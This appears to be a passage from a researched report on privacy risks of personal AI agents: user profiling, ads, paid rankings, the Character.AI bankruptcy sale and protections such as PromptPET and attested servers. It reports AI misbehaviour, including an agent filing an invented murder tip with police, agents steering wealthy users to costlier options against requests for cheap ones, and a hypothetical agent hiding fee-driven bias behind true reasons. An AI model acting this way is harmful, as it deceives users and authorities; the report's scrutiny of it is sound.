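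Companies also face lawsuits for failing to report users. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for not warning police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had identified the account eight months before the attack. OpenAI hadn't told the police because it judged that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to lower its threshold, which would mean more reports about people who pose no danger.

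A user model could help a reviewer avoid some of those mistakes. If Ines wrote that she was going to kill her sister for recommending a terrible vacuum cleaner, her past messages would show that she often exaggerates. But the reviewer would have to read more of her private history to learn this.

Agents could add false reports of their own. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* notes that, during testing, one of Anthropic's agents submitted an invented witness tip about a murder to a police website.

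### Business accounts

Business customers usually have more control over what the provider does with their data. OpenAI doesn't train on their content by default, and Anthropic's consumer privacy changes don't apply to its Team and Enterprise plans. But an employer that buys the service may be able to read what its staff type. OpenAI's policy says a business account's administrators may access and control a member's ChatGPT account, including its content.

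If Ines used her work account to buy the washing machine, OpenAI wouldn't train on the conversation unless her employer had agreed. But her employer might learn that her parents were visiting and that she makes hasty decisions under pressure, which could matter more to her than a contractor rating ChatGPT's tone.

The stronger terms may not cover every feature. In workspaces for healthcare and other regulated work, OpenAI turns off its newer form of memory by default. An administrator can turn it on, but OpenAI's contract for protecting health data doesn't cover this memory, and the company tells customers not to enter patient information while using it.

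### What ChatGPT recorded about one user

*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, May 2025) criticized the profile that ChatGPT had started to build from past chats. Willison, a software developer, got ChatGPT to print its notes by asking for everything under four headings. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced much of the output in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*.

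The profile named Willison's home town in California and described interests in pelicans, cocktails and the energy use of AI. It recorded that the account was 237 weeks old and that Willison had used it on 11 of the last 30 days. It also classed 30 of the last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and nine as bad.

Many of Willison's acquaintances could recognize the profile from these entries without a name on it. According to another entry, Willison often checks information against other sources, including when comparing prices, and asks for recalculations. This comes close to a decision-process model. A seller who knew this might avoid a false discount, which Willison would probably catch, and try a different approach.

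The profile wasn't always accurate. A reader of Schneier's blog who tried the same request found several wrong dates, one of them off by a year. When the reader asked what the notes implied about their personality, ChatGPT scored the reader on five broad traits. It correctly guessed that the reader worked in a technical field but wrongly credited them with a long attention span. An AI system can act on a wrong inference as easily as on a right one, and people can't correct inferences they don't know about.

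In July, another reader reported that ChatGPT refused to print the notes, calling them internal. Users have since gained a summary page where they can make corrections, but it doesn't show everything.

### What users cannot check

According to OpenAI, the summary page can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can list sources under an answer, such as an old chat or an email, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide) argues that the newer memory is harder to audit because it includes things ChatGPT has inferred and later revised in the background.

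Ines can read in her summary that she "prefers quiet appliances". If the summary doesn't mention that she rushes decisions under deadlines, she can't tell whether the agent has never inferred this, has inferred it but left it out, or would infer it from her old chats when needed. In the last case, there would be no entry to show or delete.

Salha-Galvan and Xu use the term "inferential leakage" for cases where a system infers sensitive things beyond what its task requires or what the user would reasonably expect. For example, a shopping assistant might infer from someone's purchases that their marriage has ended. They don't object to inference in general, since an agent can't personalize anything without it. An agent may need to infer Ines's deadline so it can choose a delivery date. This becomes a problem if the provider keeps the inference or uses it for something else.

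OpenAI says in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That promise probably wouldn't prevent it from inferring Ines's habit of rushing before deadlines, because privacy laws usually reserve the term "sensitive data" for subjects such as health, religion and sexuality. Her shopping history reveals the habit without any such data.

She also can't confirm that the provider keeps to its stated limits. She can see a chat disappear from her screen, but she can't see whether it has been deleted from the company's servers. OpenAI keeps a log of who opens user content, but its privacy pages don't offer users a way to see who has opened theirs. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which technology companies did not follow their stated privacy practices. Those studies are a reason to want outside checks, though they don't show that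 any particular AI provider is breaking its promises now.

Salha-Galvan and Xu propose audits that trace what information a system retrieves, which tools receive it and what the system stores afterwards. An agent can look up someone's medical history to recommend a restaurant and never mention it, so testing only the answers would miss the lookup. Auditors can trace these steps only if the provider gives them access to its internal systems. Without that access, outsiders must rely on other evidence, such as the leaked documents that revealed what Project Lily's reviewers see.

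## Advertising, pricing and sale of the company

A company that holds Ines's user model can sell the data, keep it and charge others for influence over her choices, or sell the business along with the data. It doesn't need a break-in or a court order to do any of this, and its terms of service may already allow it.

### Selling the data

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, often about people who have never dealt with them. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that the free browser extension Urban VPN Proxy and several related extensions were copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and passing them to an affiliated data broker. The extensions had more than eight million users.

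Brokers also sell predictions. In 2021, the American marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge after employees had sold lists of more than 30 million consumers to clients who ran mail frauds. Epsilon had used data about past behaviour to identify people who were likely to respond, so the fraudsters could target them without needing the underlying records.

A platform provider has a commercial reason not to sell user models this way, because a buyer could resell its copy of Ines's model and the provider would lose its advantage over rivals that know less about her. But data can leave a company without a sale. A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI, alleging that it wrongly disclosed the user's queries to Meta and Google. In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the user had agreed to terms that allow it to disclose prompts to third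 parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

### Selling influence and keeping the data

With advertising, the provider can earn money from the model again and again without letting anyone else see it. To choose between ads, it can estimate

expected revenue = payment per sale × probability of a sale

and show the ad with the highest result. Suppose a shop pays €20 for each washing machine it sells through an ad. If 1% of people who see the ad buy one, each showing earns the provider 20 cents on average. If the model predicts that Ines has a 5% chance of buying two days before her parents arrive, showing it to her that evening is worth €1. A better decision-process model of Ines therefore makes her attention more valuable.

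If the provider shows the ad only to people in a hurry, the shop can still guess that anyone who clicks it is in a hurry.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would choose ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads, and that users could turn personalization off. It excluded ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell user data to advertisers, and that advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

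Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on its other apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin or trade union membership to choose ads. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. Meta announced these rules before it released its Muse agent.

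Google said in December 2025, and again in January 2026, that the Gemini app had no ads and that it had no plans to add them. It does show ads alongside AI answers in its search engine. Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay free of ads. Either company can change its position. OpenAI's chief executive called ads a last resort less than two years before the company started testing them.

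Ines's haste before deadlines isn't among the subjects that OpenAI and Meta exclude, though it would be more useful to an appliance seller than her religion. OpenAI's promise not to show chats to advertisers keeps a shop from reading about her parents' visit, but OpenAI could still use what it knows about the visit to decide when to show her the shop's ad.

### An agent that ranks the options

An ad shown under an answer can be labeled, but if the agent itself orders a washing machine for Ines, she may see only a receipt. She would then need to know which machines it passed over to tell whether an advertiser's payment had affected its choice.

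Suppose the agent gives each machine the score

score = V + wF,

where V is the machine's value to Ines after she has paid for it, F is the fee the seller pays the provider, and w is the weight the provider puts on fees. One machine is worth €100 to her and pays no fee. Another is worth €92 and pays €30. When w is zero, the agent picks the first. When w is 0.3, the second wins with a score of 101, so Ines loses €8 and the provider gains €30. The agent could give her entirely true reasons for its choice, such as a quiet motor and delivery on Thursday.

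A user model would also help the provider hide the bias. If the model predicts that Ines always compares prices but never checks how much electricity a machine uses, the agent could favor sellers whose machines are cheap to buy and expensive to run. An agent trained to increase the provider's income could learn which drawbacks each user overlooks without anyone deliberately programming it to.

The line between a paid ranking and an honest one can be unclear. In September 2025, OpenAI let some American users buy products inside ChatGPT, with the seller paying a fee on each sale. It said that products sold this way got no preference in the results. But when several sellers offered the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout feature. This could be convenient for buyers, but it also favored sellers who paid OpenAI.

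In an e-book trial by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to promote sponsored books more than doubled the share of readers who chose one, which shows how strong such a bias could be. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could look for it by giving an agent the same request many times and changing only the fees.

### Agents that upsell without being paid

An agent can steer its user toward expensive options even when no seller pays it to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago. The agent recommended a $91 economy ticket when it had no personal information. When it had access to the user's data, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

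The researchers tested 13 AI models in about 325,000 trials. Each agent recommended five options from a list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programs in computer science. Every user saw the same list at the same prices.

The 32 users were invented and all had the name Alex. They covered every combination of five two-way differences: rich or struggling, senior or entry-level job, healthy or chronically ill, stable or disrupted life, and expensive or poor neighborhood. Half were therefore rich and half were struggling, with the other four traits balanced between the groups. Their requests were identical and contained no hint of income. The researchers then measured

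gap = average recommended price for rich users − average recommended price for struggling users.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category that produced reliable results. Here are the gaps for four of the models:

| Model | Flights, full profile | Flights, profile without finances | Flights, emails only | Insurance per month, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
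| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $59 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $91 | $217 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $41 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $5 | $56 |

More capable models still showed the effect, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. The small GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but barely used them, which suggests that an agent can have this information without acting on it.

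Most of the change came from recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with private information raised the average flight price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for struggling ones. For insurance, they raised the average price by $172 for rich users and lowered it by $14 for struggling ones, though the decrease could have been due to chance.

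A higher price can suit the user. Rich travelers may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and the agents recommended those kinds of flights to them. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test, because the user has ruled out paying for comfort. On these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for struggling ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so these two mostly did as the user asked. When agents recommended a more expensive option, they rarely mentioned that a cheaper one existed.

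Setting a price limit worked better than asking for something cheap. When users set a limit of $200 for a flight, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ines would be safer telling her agent to spend no more than €400 than telling it to find a bargain.

The effect of hiding part of the profile depended on which part was hidden. Hiding the financial part almost eliminated the gap, but hiding the employment part widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the agent relied more on the financial information it still had.

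Agents could also infer users' wealth from email. Each user's inbox held ten messages, two for each trait, with the same subject lines for rich and struggling users. A message about taxes mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in the rich version and wages of $31,400 in the other. When the agents could see only the subject lines, none of the 13 models had a significant gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 when it could open two messages, compared with $59 when it had the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents open the financial messages first and that the messages they read later dilute the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, limited to two messages, chose both financial ones in 97% of trials.

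Asking another company's agent for a second opinion might not help much. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely gave the expensive recommendations to the same users, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95.

The invented users were either clearly rich or clearly struggling, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for most people. Each trial was a single request, and the study did not test telling the agents to ignore personal circumstances. No advertiser or seller took part, so the study doesn't measure how payments from them would affect the agents. But a provider that earned a percentage of each sale would profit from this bias without having to create it, and would lose income by fixing it.

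### Different prices for different people

A seller can also change the price itself. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers, to estimate the effects of basing prices on each customer's characteristics. Personalized prices raised expected profit 19% above the best single price. Over 60% of customers would have paid less, but customers as a whole would have been worse off, as in the microwave example.

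There is less evidence that shops do this to ordinary consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined companies that sell pricing tools and reported in January 2025 that the tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Its examples were hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results.

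In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners had volunteers check the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said these were random tests that used no personal data, and ended them later that month. The results show that customers can pay different prices without noticing, but not that anyone used a model of the customer to set them.

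A shop with Ines's user model could keep its listed price the same and send discount codes only to people who would not buy otherwise. If the model predicted that she would pay full price on Thursday, she would get no code. She would have trouble finding this out, because she doesn't see what other customers receive.

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use an algorithm and customers' personal data to set prices to tell customers they do so. The European Union has required a similar notice since 2022. The California Department of Justice lists the practice, also called surveillance pricing, among the subjects its attorney general focused on in January 2026.

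Customers learn from these notices that a price is personalized, but not what other people pay. The notices also wouldn't cover what the agents did in the flight experiment, because each ticket had the same price for everyone and the agents changed only which tickets the user saw.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. A buyer could use their conversations to learn a great deal about how people respond to pressure or affection.

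When a user asked whether a conversation would stay confidential, a Character.AI chatbot said it would share nothing without "explicit permission", according to a Justice Department filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. The department called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1, while looking for a buyer.

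The timing matters because of a rule the US Congress adopted in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. If a company's privacy policy bans such a transfer on the day it files for bankruptcy, the company can transfer the data only with a judge's approval, after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court. A company that rewrites its policy before filing may avoid the ban. In this case, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and Lucy Thomson took the role on November 18.

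By then, Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed only a day earlier. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

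The attorneys general argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policies, refuse requests to delete data, and pass the data on without telling the users or the court. They pointed to the company's earlier statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They asked the judge to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

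Character.AI announced the result of the auction on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including its AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million. CNA reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a technology license and some of the company's legal claims.

Character.AI denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of under-18s would not. Excluding under-18s meets one of the states' main demands. The company also said the buyer was "committed" to high privacy standards, but that assurance, made in a press release, is weaker than a contract term or a court order.

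In early December, the sale still needed the judge's approval. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sale around December 31. On December 3, the attorneys general and the ombudsman asked the court to delay the hearing by a week, Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

### Why a new owner may not keep the old promises

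People disagree about how far a company's privacy policy binds a buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the new owner would be bound by the old policy but could change its practices if users consented, and might offer them incentives to consent. The attorneys general read the November sale terms as not binding the buyer to the policy. Both could be right, because consumer law may hold a buyer to promises that the sale contract omits, but users might have to rely on a regulator to enforce those promises.

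Suppose the company that runs Ines's agent promises never to use her model for advertising, then goes bankrupt. A buyer that pays a high price for the company needs to earn the money back, and could require her to accept new terms before she can open the agent again. Because the agent stores years of her preferences, she might agree rather than start over. The buyer could drop the old company's voluntary practices even more easily. In October, the states warned that a future owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' use, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

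A company that leaves some records out of a sale may still sell what it learned from them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations. Those models may retain traces of chats that the buyer never receives, so the states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children under 13. For an agent with a trained twin of its user, the same remedy would mean deleting the twin along with the messages.

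The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar sale after filing for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit research institute won the auction with a $305 million offer and accepted new limits on how they could use the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). 23andMe's customers had some idea of who the new owner would be, but Character.AI's opening bidder did not name its parent company or investors in the sale contract.

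About 1.9 million of 23andMe's roughly 15 million customers had asked the company to delete their data by June 2025, before the sale closed. Ines could ask for her agent's records to be deleted if she heard about a bankruptcy in time, but she would lose everything that made the agent useful to her unless she could first move its model of her somewhere else.

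## Keeping the model out of the provider's reach

A company can't leak, sell or hand over a user model that it never received in readable form. Ines could keep her user model from the platform provider in three ways. She could store it at home and send a hosted AI model only what each task needs, run the AI model at home as well, or rent a server whose operator can't read the data on it. Each arrangement has to protect the user model from the provider, a thief, a court, and anyone who buys the company.

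### Storing the model at home

Suppose the agent's program and files are on Ines's own computer, but a company hosts the AI model. To find her a washing machine, the program sends the model her price limit, her dislike of noise and her Saturday deadline. The provider can read all three, but it learns nothing about her pension or her sister unless the program sends that information too.

Ines's privacy therefore depends on what the program sends. Storing OpenClaw's USER.md at home, for example, does little to hide it from the provider, because the hosted model receives the whole file every session. A program that sends only part of the profile still reveals a little more with each request. After a few dozen purchases, the provider's logs could contain most of her preference profile.

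A thief who broke into the provider, or a company that bought it, would get those logs but not the full model. A court could order the provider to produce the logs and Ines to produce the files.

Schneier (2025) argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* for separating people's data stores from AI systems altogether. Building AI models and protecting data take different skills, so specialists could improve each without waiting for the other. Users could also see what data an AI system relies on and correct it. For Ines, a separate store would make it easier to leave a provider whose new owner changed the terms, because she could connect the same data to another company's AI.

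Schneier sets six requirements for such a store:

- Many services can add data to it, including preferences that other systems have inferred.
- Many different AI models can use it.
- It can prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that its data is accurate.
- The user decides who can see which parts, can withdraw access, and can check who has looked.
- It resists attempts to change the data as well as attempts to read it.
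- People can use it without security training.

Schneier works at Inrupt on an extension of Solid, a data ownership protocol started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. With Solid, people keep their data in a personal store called a pod, and apps ask for permission to read or change it. A pod can be on a home computer or with a hosting company.

Ines can withdraw an AI company's access to a separate store, but she can't take back what the company has already read. The store would also be more attractive to thieves, because it would gather information that is now scattered among many companies.

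### Disguising the requests

Software on the user's computer can also disguise requests before sending them. Yang and colleagues built PromptPET to do this. Suppose a 35-year-old in Mountain View tells a chatbot they were recently diagnosed with depression and asks for a nearby therapist. A small AI model on the user's computer looks for details that match a list of 656 interests and characteristics used in advertising, and estimates how much each detail matters to the answer.

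PromptPET then chooses one of four actions for each detail. It can delete the age, replace "depression" with "health", or change Mountain View to Palo Alto. It can also keep the request for a therapist and add a decoy request for a dentist, then remove the dentists from the chatbot's answer.

The researchers tested PromptPET on 2,182 messages that people had sent to a real chatbot. GPT-4.1 played the provider, answering the messages and building profiles of their authors. The privacy score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the disguise hides more of the profile. The usefulness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answer matches the answer to the original message. These are the results at the strongest setting:

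| Method | Privacy | Usefulness | Messages scoring above 0.5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Deleting details | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replacing details with similar ones | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Making details more general | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Adding decoys | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
| PromptPET, choosing among all four | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

Deleting details often removed something the chatbot needed, and about a quarter of the messages became private but got poor answers. Decoys avoid this problem because the original request stays in the message. PromptPET used decoys for 84.8% of the details. At this setting, its more complicated rules did barely better than using decoys for everything.

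In 17.5% of cases, the answer remained useful but the provider could still profile the author, usually from the surrounding context. PromptPET also added a median of 11.6 seconds to each message, while the chatbot took 4.7 seconds to answer.

The test covered only single messages and assumed that the provider would not try to see through the disguise. A personal agent may use the same provider for years. If Ines's agent asked about quiet washing machines six times in a week, with a different decoy each time, the provider could identify her real interest because it was the only one repeated. Decoys also stop working once the agent acts, since it will order only the machine Ines wants.

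### Running the AI at home

If the AI model runs on Ines's computer too, no provider sees her requests. Her computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, also called parameters:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

PromptPET's local model has 12 billion parameters and uses about 4 bits for each, so the formula gives 6 GB. It actually used about 9 GB of a graphics card's memory, partly because a model also needs room for the text it is processing. One commenter on Hacker News put the limit for a computer with 16 GB of memory at 12 to 20 billion parameters, which fits these figures. Some of the largest open-weight models (models anyone can download) have about a trillion parameters. Storing the parameters alone would take about 500 GB at 4 bits each.

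Open-weight models have historically been six to 12 months behind the best commercial ones, according to *Guardian Angels*, and most homes can't run the best open-weight models, so a home agent is usually even further behind. No known study measures how much worse a personal agent is when it runs on an ordinary home computer in late 2026.

The gap probably matters more for some jobs than for others. A simple statistical method made better use of survey records than an AI model did, so predicting Ines's choices may not require a leading model. The AI wardens that protected people from manipulation didn't require one either. A home computer might do these jobs well but do poorly on long tasks, such as organizing a house move.

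A digital twin that keeps training on its user would need more powerful hardware. Branwen's planned prototype uses a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the essay suggests training it on Nvidia H100s, chips made for data centers.

If Ines runs everything at home, neither the provider nor any company that later buys it holds the model, but she becomes responsible for security. Malware could copy the whole model, as it copied an OpenClaw user's memory files in February. A burglar could take the computer. A relative who knew her password could read what the agent had concluded about her, or change it. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the computer while it is off, but an agent that works through the night needs the computer on and the files unlocked.

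Ines could also lose the model to a fire or a disk failure. A backup would prevent that, but it would be another copy to protect. If she encrypted the backup and lost the key, she could never open it.

If a user keeps the model on her computer at home, the police generally need a warrant to search her home, and she would usually find out about the search. With a hosted service, the police may be able to get her data from the provider without her knowing. But a warrant can cover everything on her computer, as Bradley Heppner found, and an opponent in a lawsuit could still demand her files.

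### How a server can keep its operator out

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop a server's operator from reading the data the server processes. The data stays encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts it only inside the protected part, where the operator's other software can't read it.

Ines can't inspect a data center, so her device needs evidence that it is dealing with such a server before it sends anything. Remote attestation provides this evidence in the form of a signed statement from the hardware about the software that the server is running. In a typical design, it works like this:

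1. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its software, a number that changes if anyone alters the software. The server also creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which stays in the protected part.
2. Ines's device sends the server a random number and asks for a statement. The hardware returns Sign(f, k, n), where f is the software's fingerprint, k is the public key and n is the random number. Only a genuine chip should be able to produce the signature.
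3. Her device checks the signature and looks for f on a list of approved software. If both checks succeed, it uses k to set up an encrypted session and sends her request.
4. The server decrypts the request in the protected part, runs the AI model there and returns an encrypted answer.

Each item in the statement prevents a different attack. Without f, a genuine chip could be running software that copies every request. Without k, an impostor could pass on a real server's statement and have Ines's device encrypt the request with the impostor's own key. Without n, someone who had stolen a server's private key could keep using an old statement.

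If her user model has to stay on the server between sessions, the server can store it encrypted with a key that only her device holds. Her device checks the server, then sends the key to the protected part for the length of the session. Anyone who copied the server's disk would get only encrypted data.

### Systems in use

Since 2024, iPhones have sent Apple's servers some requests that are too demanding for the phone to handle. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging. The servers delete each request after answering it, and change their storage keys at every restart so that any leftover data becomes unreadable. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The phone also encrypts each request so that only a few of Apple's servers can open it, and the system that picks those servers has no information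 about who sent the request.

The phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple promises to publish every version of that software for researchers to examine. It has also released source code for some parts, including the software that creates and checks the attestations, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

Apple first ran the system entirely on its own chips. In June 2026, it announced that Google's data centers would handle some requests on Nvidia chips, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). These include the most demanding tasks, such as those that require a model to use tools, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple bases its attestation on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so a fault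 in one company's chips should not be enough to defeat it. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google introduced a similar system in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the system discards user data at the end of each session and gives administrators no access to it. But outsiders could check less of this system than of Apple's. The phone trusts a key that Google's internal systems give only to servers they have approved. In the first release, Google published fingerprints of the software but did not let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which it planned to allow later.

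Meta built Private Processing to offer AI features in WhatsApp without gaining access to people's messages. Meta (2025) says that using it must be optional. Meta first used the system to summarize messages and help people write them, and in 2026, according to PPC Land, also used it for Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI assistant.

Smaller companies can offer this kind of protection too. Tinfoil, a startup, runs open-weight models in trusted execution environments, and developers can build their own service with OpenPCC, an open-source framework described by InfoQ (2025).

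### What independent reviewers found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its release. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One of the eight was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness, which the random number n is meant to ensure. Two less serious issues, listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), could have let someone work out which user had sent a request.

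Meta addressed all 28 issues before release, according to CyberInsider (2026). A second security company, NCC Group, found 21 more, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group judged the system's privacy protections strong overall but warned about the components they depend on. Outsiders caught serious mistakes by a company with Meta's resources, which is a good reason to be wary of a service that no outsider has reviewed.

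NCC Group also spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the system protected users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could still get out if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Google designs the AI chips and runs the central system that approves the servers, so it could approve a server that copied user data.

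The reviewers considered this unavoidable, because the maker of any chip that processes readable data could build in a hidden way to extract it. In theory, a server could compute on data that stays encrypted. Cryptographers can do this for simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation. The review did not cover the AMD processor platform that part of Google's system runs on, or the phone apps that use the system.

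### Weaknesses in the hardware

Trusted execution environments can fail. Researchers have broken the protections of several processors, sometimes with physical access to the machine and sometimes by measuring indirect signs of the processor's activity, such as how long a calculation took. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the manufacturer holds the keys and could choose or be forced to share access with others.

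Apple's design assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server. The attacker can't tell which server will receive a particular person's request, so breaking into one would expose only a small share of all requests.

Storage creates further risks. Trail of Bits found flaws in how some of these systems used disk encryption that could let attackers with access to the disks read and change confidential data.

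### Adding memory to servers that forget

The systems from Apple, Google and Meta delete user data soon after using it, but a personal agent has to remember its user. The simplest solution is to keep the user model on Ines's device and send the relevant parts to a protected server with each request. This would suit a user model stored as text files, such as OpenClaw's, and the provider could no longer read what she sent.

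A digital twin wouldn't fit this arrangement, because it stores what it learns about its user in its weights, which are too large to send with every request. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that a server that trains an AI model on personal data can't guarantee that it keeps no trace of that data. The twin's server would have to store the weights, encrypted with Ines's key. If she wanted the twin to work while she slept, she would also have to leave the key in the protected part overnight, which would give an attacker more time to get at it.

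A server used by only one person would also lose Apple's defense against physical attacks, because an attacker who found out which server held Ines's twin would know which machine to break into.

Attestation also doesn't show that the software is good for the user. If the approved software sent a summary of every conversation to an advertising system, the attestation would still be accurate. Someone has to examine each new version, and a new owner of the company could release one that keeps more data. A public log would help researchers notice the change, but users' devices might accept the update automatically. Ines would be safer if nobody could change the software on her server without her approval.

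A court also can't get readable data from a provider that has none, but it might try to make the provider change its software. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after getting into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether they could force a company to write such software.

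### Branwen's case for a dedicated server

Branwen expects AI models to become so good at hacking that a digital twin will need extreme security. *Guardian Angels* argues that ordinary cloud hosting is inadequate in the United States because of the third-party doctrine, and because hackers have obtained user data with forged police requests. The remaining options are home computers and servers whose operators can't read the data stored on them.

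The essay warns that people who favor local models often start from that preference, look for reasons afterwards, and treat the user's time as worthless. It quotes Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal: "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will." It adds that homes have limited electricity and unreliable internet connections.

Branwen therefore expects twins to run on dedicated, tamper-proof servers in data centers. Users would connect over an encrypted link, check the attestation and occasionally reinstall the server's software, for example to upgrade the twin. The operator would be unable to hand over the data, no matter who asked. Branwen hopes that privacy law will catch up once twins are common.

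The essay also considers who should run such a service. A volunteer open-source project can't easily pay for full-time security staff, and attackers have slipped malicious code into open-source projects before. A nonprofit might not raise enough money for the hardware. Branwen settles on a startup that sells subscriptions, publishes most or all of its software and leaves voting control with its founders. Publishing the software would let outsiders check what the attested servers run, but users would still depend on the founders not to change course or sell the company.

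Branwen overstates the legal argument in writing that the third-party doctrine "destroys all privacy rights" in ordinary cloud services. The Supreme Court has limited the doctrine, and federal investigators have been getting warrants for chats. The point about convenience is more persuasive, because iPhone owners already use attested servers without setting anything up. But those servers don't keep a request after handling it, and neither Apple's nor Google's documents describe anything like a server that stores one person's twin for years.

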